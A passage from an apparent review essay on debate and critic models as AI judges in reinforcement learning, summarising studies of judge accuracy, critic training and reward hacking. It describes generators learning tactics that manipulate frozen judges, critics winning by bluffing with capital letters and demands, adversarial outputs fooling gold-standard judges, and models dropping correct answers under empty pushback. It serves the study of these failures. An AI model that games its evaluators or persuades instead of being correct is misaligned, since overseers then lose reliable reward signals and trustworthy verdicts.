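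Judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the published figures imply that the judge accepted wrong answers about 28 percentage points less often and correct ones about as often as before. The original paper reports that false positives fell by only 7.3 to 10.0 points across the three successful pairings, but those figures must be measured as a share of all answers rather than of wrong ones. False positives matter in training because each one rewards a wrong answer.

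A single critique was enough in the successful pairings, where leaving out the later speeches made no measurable difference and left the verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code, since adding a second consultant did not close the gap for the larger Qwen pair.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however, because it can make a judge worse. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy. But it did just as well when it saw only the answer, so a developer using that pair would gain nothing from the critic.

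### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between their original pairings by two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The second is that the critic must be better at checking answers than at producing them, which isn't enough on its own because it was true in all five pairings.

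The judge must also check an objection rather than take it on trust. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. The three successful judges did so in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these two judges often just summarised what it had said.

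There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the data can't show whether the second condition matters on its own. The follow-up gives a reason to doubt that it does. The larger Qwen pair's judge classified 87.5% of answers correctly when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, so some drop would happen anyway, but this judge had supposedly checked the problem for itself in 98% of the debates reviewed. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges simply accepting what a better-informed critic says. The successful judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of their critics', which is consistent with that explanation.

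Models also change their answers in response to criticism that contains no information. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer science questions, then gave them feedback that challenged, questioned or supported the answer without adding any scientific content. Qwen3-max, a large model, switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 6.98% of biology questions. Xu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the answers that were right at first, but their table gives shares of all questions. If the table is correct, the model abandoned about one right answer in seven. Rewarding the final answer hardly helped, because it can encourage harmful changes along with useful ones. When Xu and colleagues rewarded models for correcting errors and penalised them for abandoning right answers, a small Qwen model's accuracy after feedback rose from 38% to 51%.

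Copying the critic does little harm if the critic is honest and knows more than the judge. The critics in these tests had no stake in the verdict, but a critic trained to win is rewarded when the judge sides with it.

### Training a generator against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic to win debates. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both the generator, which solved a competition maths problem, and the critic, which objected to the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was $r$, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

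The judge was frozen, meaning that training never updated it. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
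| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45% of what the judge-only run lost by not having the answer key.

With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic it stayed near the peak. This difference matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there.

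The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{A_c R_w-A_w R_c}{\sqrt{(A_c+A_w)(R_c+R_w)(A_c+R_c)(A_w+R_w)}}$$

where $A_c$ and $A_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1 and random ones 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If it later accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96 but the MCC falls to 0.20. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

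Without a critic, the generator learned tactics for influencing the judge instead of solving the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not use these tactics late in training, though it still skipped steps.

Slower learning could also explain part of the delay in judge hacking. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value and used only half of each batch to train the generator. A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning doesn't so easily explain the higher peak, but that difference is small and rests on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate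 has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They also tried having the judge choose the better of two solutions, as raters do in ordinary RLHF. The generator hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that assessed a single solution. Comparisons may help when raters use a scale differently from one another, but they didn't protect against hacking here.

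### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs, its objections grew longer and it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a commentary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy then collapsed. Limiting the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. However, even a 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

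Arcadia Alignment, a research group that also studies debate training, writes the ideal form of this game as

$$\max_a\ \min_c\ J(a,c)$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's confidence in answer $a$ after reading critique $c$. The generator looks for the answer that best survives the strongest objection. Here are some invented confidence values for two answers to one problem:

| | No critique | Critique of real flaws | Critique that sways the judge regardless |
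|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A critique of real flaws switches training from favouring the wrong answer to favouring the correct one. If the critic wins against every answer, the generator can't learn which answers are better. The judge can therefore be too harsh on every answer and still be useful, as long as it is harsher on the wrong ones.

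This may explain a result that at first seems to conflict with Kenton's. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the generator became more accurate even though the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. If correct answers still won more often than wrong ones, the generator could keep improving. The experiments also differed in that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long the model could reason.

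It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment used selection to imitate training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. On ten programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this drop, and choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable further difference. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small effect. In Kenton's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic. A generator in training can change far more than selection from 50 samples allows, and may eventually learn to defeat any fixed critic.

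Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to give the strongest evidence against every solution, but after training both kinds made the same objections. Some were about real gaps in the reasoning and others about trivial ambiguities in the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly accept this behaviour. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues a case whatever the facts, and they would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator. But they admit that their critics relied heavily on superficial persuasion, such as capital letters and demands that the judge reject the answer.

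Letting the generator rebut the critique can help if the judge is very weak. When the judge could not reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words, the critic often won by bluffing. Adding a rebuttal raised this judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, as Elasky and colleagues also found. Rebuttals seem to matter mainly when false objections would otherwise succeed.

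In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So even a critic that knows the answer and has an incentive to be honest may fail to convince the judge.

### How far a judge can be fooled

Kenton and colleagues hold that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang tested whether a judge's resistance to hacking depends on this gap or on the judge's own accuracy. Two small models learned grade-school maths from a range of frozen AI judges, in 12 combinations and without a critic.

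Judges accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but the models' accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. The larger model gained 5.4 points when the reward came from an answer key instead, so the judges limited that model's improvement. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with the answer key.

Wang measured how far each judge was fooled by

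$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

where $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and $f$ is the share later. One judge went from 27% to 86%, which gives an $h$ of about 0.81.

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less at the end (rank correlation −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. But size did not predict this well across families, because judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

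The results for how quickly judges were fooled were less clear. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the size of that lead being the main cause, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve the problems about as well as that model, so the study hardly tests Kenton's case of a weaker judge. For now, a developer has better reason to trust a judge's measured accuracy than its size.

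### From checkable answers to contested arguments

All the debate results in this section come from reading questions, mathematics, code and logic, where researchers could compare verdicts with correct answers. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the results will transfer to tasks that are harder to check. They suggest, but did not test, that a critic could expose a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. Kenton and colleagues call transfer the most critical open question. They list value judgments among the tasks that most need such methods, but warn that without an objective truth a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

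How much carries over probably depends on the objection. A critic could make at least four against the death-penalty argument:

| Objection | What the judge could check | Would Raters A and B agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts almost never convict innocent people | Records of wrongful convictions | Probably |
| The writer says nothing about deterrence | The text | Yes |
| Stricter standards of proof might be enough | Whether such standards would prevent most errors | In part |
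| A small risk of error is acceptable | Nothing that would settle it | No |

The first two work much like objections to a proof or a program. Arguments might be easier to judge in one respect, because a real flaw in the reasoning counts directly when the judge is rating the reasoning itself. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepted an objection to a step might still have to solve the problem.

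Unlike the other objections, the fourth could let a critic win without misleading anyone. If the judge shares B's tolerance of risk, the critic will learn to appeal to that tolerance, and the generator will learn to write arguments that suit B. Rewarding the critic with $1-r$ also trains it to attack every argument, however good. The judge will accept some objection to almost any position on the death penalty, so the generator might learn to claim as little as possible.

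On questions of value, a developer would also lose the measurements that made these experiments informative. Nobody could test Elasky's first condition, that the critic classifies answers better than the judge, or calculate the MCC, because these questions have no correct classifications to count. The developer would see the reward rise without knowing whether the arguments were improving or the judge was being hacked.

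Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how this could fail. In its experiments, models trained against AI judges on tasks without an answer key, and a stronger "gold-standard" judge then evaluated them. Models trained against judges that reason before deciding scored well by learning to produce adversarial outputs that fooled the gold-standard judge too. The same outputs scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark with an AI judge. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, so the two probably shared weaknesses. An unrelated judge would be a better check, though the Arena-Hard result suggests that some weaknesses are common to many models.

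Planting flaws in arguments, as McAleese and colleagues did with code, would give a firmer test. They chose the method partly so that it would also work for open-ended tasks. A researcher could take a well-regarded argument and insert a false premise, delete its reply to an obvious objection, or change the meaning of a key word halfway through. The researcher could then count how often the critic finds the flaw, how often the judge accepts the critic's objection to it, and how often the judge accepts invented objections to the original version. This would test both of Elasky's conditions on real arguments, but only for flaws that researchers know how to plant.
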